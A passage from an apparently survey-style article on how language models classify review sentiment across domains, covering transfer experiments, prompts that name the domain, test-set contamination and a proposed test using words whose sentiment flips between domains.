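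The errors had little to do with domains. In French, the commercial models classified 99.2% of the negative reviews correctly but only 91.6% to 94.4% of the positive ones. Between 67% and 79% of the positive reviews they missed contained words such as "mais" (but) or "problème", usually because a satisfied customer had mentioned a fault. Even very short reviews can indicate the product, such as one that describes the purchase as superb for magnificent photos.

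Other recent results also suggest that polarity is not the main difficulty. In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026), models labelled opinions in laptop and restaurant reviews, and their polarity labels matched human ones with an $F_1$ near 90%. They did worse on laptops overall, largely because they also had to choose among 112 categories of product feature, compared with 12 for restaurants.

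Smaller models trained on labelled reviews are more affected by a change of domain. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that classifiers for Marathi, an Indian language, did noticeably worse on other domains when trained on only one, and performed more consistently when trained on three.

One result goes against the idea of supplying the domain. Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026), in *RoIt-XMASA*, collected 36,000 Italian and Romanian reviews of books, films and music, labelled with one, two, four or five stars. They used adversarial training to remove traces of both domain and language from a multilingual model's vectors, and its average $F_1$ rose from 61.6 to 66.2. Reviews of books, films and music probably share most of their opinion words, so removing the domain would have lost little useful information. Adding camera reviews would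 have made the test harder. The best of four open models with roughly seven or eight billion weights, prompted with five examples, scored 58.4, but all four were small and some were already old in 2026.

### From film reviews and tweets to 20,000 Amazon reviews

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to the transfer tests in earlier sections. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers on top of two small, unchanged Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion weights, using either 14,186 film-review sentences or the same number of tweets. They then applied these classifiers, without retraining or adjustment, to 20,000 Amazon reviews, half of them positive.

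The classifiers start from the model's *margin*, which compares the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers:

$$M(x)=\log p(\text{positive}\mid x)-\log p(\text{negative}\mid x)$$

On its own, Qwen labels a review positive when the margin $M$ is above zero. The simplest trained classifier uses only $M$, so in practice it can only move the cut-off. If the cut-off moves to −1, a review with a margin of −0.5 changes from negative to positive.

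The fuller version adds eight numbers that measure how strongly the model's internal vectors point towards joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Khan and colleagues found each emotion's direction by taking the average vector of texts labelled with that emotion and subtracting the average for the other seven. As a control, they replaced these directions with random ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on the Amazon reviews.

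| Method | Films, 0.5B | Films, 3B | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 92.24 | 94.13 | 92.13 | 94.67 |
| Margin with a learned cut-off | 92.05 | 95.86 | 92.13 | 95.78 |
| Margin and emotions | 93.63 | 95.90 | 92.65 | 95.48 |
| Margin and random directions | 92.57 | 95.85 | 92.24 | 95.68 |

The models started at 92% to 95% without any training on reviews, so the classifiers could add little. For the larger model, nearly all the improvement came from changing the cut-off. On film sentences, this raised accuracy from 81.0% to 91.3%, so Qwen had ranked the sentences fairly well but its original cut-off was in the wrong place. The new cut-off also helped on Amazon reviews, probably because the bias came more from the model and its prompt than from the film sentences.

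The emotion features transferred less reliably, because something the classifier had learned about emotion in tweets was slightly wrong for product reviews. For the larger model trained on tweets, they raised accuracy on other tweets from 92.5% to 94.0% but lowered it on Amazon reviews by 0.3 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.47).

The experiment can't measure transfer loss, because Khan and colleagues didn't train a classifier on Amazon reviews for comparison. With the larger model, every trained classifier was more accurate on Amazon than on its own domain. Amazon reviews may be easier to classify because they are longer and so usually contain more evidence. According to Tran and colleagues, they average 76 words in one common sample, against 20 for film-review sentences.

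The Amazon sample also mixes products, and the study reports a single accuracy for all of them, so a model could misclassify every review whose sentiment depends on the word "lightweight" and still score 95%.

### Prompts that name the domain

Some researchers put the domain in the prompt. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, told eleven open models that they were judging film reviews. They compared ways of obtaining an answer and a level of confidence, but didn't try leaving the domain out. The prompt in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) calls each text a "movie sentence" and names the benchmark it comes from.

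No published experiment appears to compare prompts with and without the domain on the same reviews, or to measure accuracy separately on reviews that depend on flipped words. Comparing results from different papers wouldn't show whether naming the domain helps, because wording alone has a large effect. Khan and colleagues tried four prompts that asked for the sentiment of a text without naming a domain. On film sentences, the larger Qwen model scored between 79.2% and 87.8%, depending on the prompt. A difference of that size between a prompt that mentions films and one that doesn't could therefore come from other differences in wording.

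### Reviews the model has already read

High scores on public reviews may also come from *contamination*, meaning that the model's training data included the test reviews and their ratings. Researchers have posted the standard review collections online with their labels, and companies train language models on large amounts of web text.

The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) lists film-review sentences, IMDB, Amazon and Yelp among the datasets researchers routinely use to test language models. The Amazon collection used in the twelve-pair tests has been public since 2007.

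Suppose a model remembers the labels of a share $c$ of the test reviews and gets a share $a$ of the others right. Its measured accuracy is

$$A=c+(1-c)\,a$$

If the measured accuracy $A$ is 95% and the model remembers 30% of the labels, its accuracy on new reviews is 92.9%, or 90% if it remembers half. Memory could also hide a transfer loss, since a model that has read the labels of both domains will do well on both. Outsiders normally can't check $c$, the share of labels remembered, for a commercial model. A model can also benefit from having read a review without remembering its exact rating.

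Tran and colleagues start from this problem. They argue that strong results may reflect memory, and that adaptation methods may seem useful only because smaller models remember less. They therefore compared three sizes of one model family. That makes the comparison more orderly, but any of the three may still have read the test sentences. As they acknowledge, their adaptation methods also used the unlabelled test texts during training, so their results don't describe reviews that are new to the classifier.

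Naming the benchmark in the prompt, as *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* does, might help a model recall labels that it would not recall from the sentence alone.

Recent reviews are a better safeguard. *Exploring Zero-Shot ACSA with Unified Meaning Representation in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested models on three established collections and added a newer set of shoe reviews because it was unlikely to be in the models' training data. Later models may train on any published collection, so the safest choice is reviews posted after the model's training data ends.

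### A test for flipped words

A test could start from words that people have confirmed change sentiment between domains, such as the 12 to 15 per domain that Wang and colleagues found. It would use recent reviews containing those words, half from a domain where the word is praise and half from one where it is a complaint. Two readers who know the product would check each label, since a star rating can reflect late delivery rather than the product. A second group of reviews, matched for length and rating, would contain stable words such as "great" and "disappointing".

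Each model would then classify every review under four kinds of prompt:

- one that asks for the sentiment and says nothing about the product;
- one that adds a sentence of similar length with no useful information, such as the language of the review;
- one that gives the correct domain;
- one that gives a wrong domain, for example by presenting a camera review as a review of a novel.

Using several wordings of each sentence would average out differences in phrasing. The important figure is the accuracy gain on the flipped words from giving the model the correct domain instead of the uninformative sentence, minus the same gain on the stable words. Giving the wrong domain tests whether the model uses the information. If it does, accuracy should fall on short reviews that depend on "lightweight" and barely change on those that say "great".

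Comparing only the labels would miss smaller effects. A model might call "very lightweight" positive under every prompt but with much less confidence when the product is a novel, and this would show up in the margin that Khan and colleagues used. Cook and Song found that confidence taken from a model's probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than asking the model how sure it was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, methods that score the labels by their probabilities averaged 0.74 to 0.77, while methods that use only the model's written answers averaged 0.57 to 0.66.

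The test would need a lot of raw text. Suppose that, on reviews with words that flip sentiment between domains, naming the domain in the prompt corrects 12% of the answers and turns 4% from right to wrong, a net gain of 8 points. The 95% interval would be plus or minus 3.8 points with 400 such reviews and 2.4 with 1,000. If "lightweight" occurs in 1% of film reviews, finding 400 that contain it means searching about 40,000. Old reviews would be easier to collect but would understate the gain. If a model had memorized the labels of 30% of them, its answers on those would be the same under every prompt, and the measured gain would fall from 8 points to 5.6.

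The test words also have to be ones that papers haven't already used as examples. "Unpredictable", which is good for a plot and bad for steering, has been the textbook example since Turney used it in 2002, and *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) still uses it to explain why its word lists need different seed words for each domain. A language model has probably seen that explanation many times in training, so a correct answer on "unpredictable" would be weak evidence of how it handles words that change sentiment between domains but haven't been discussed in papers.
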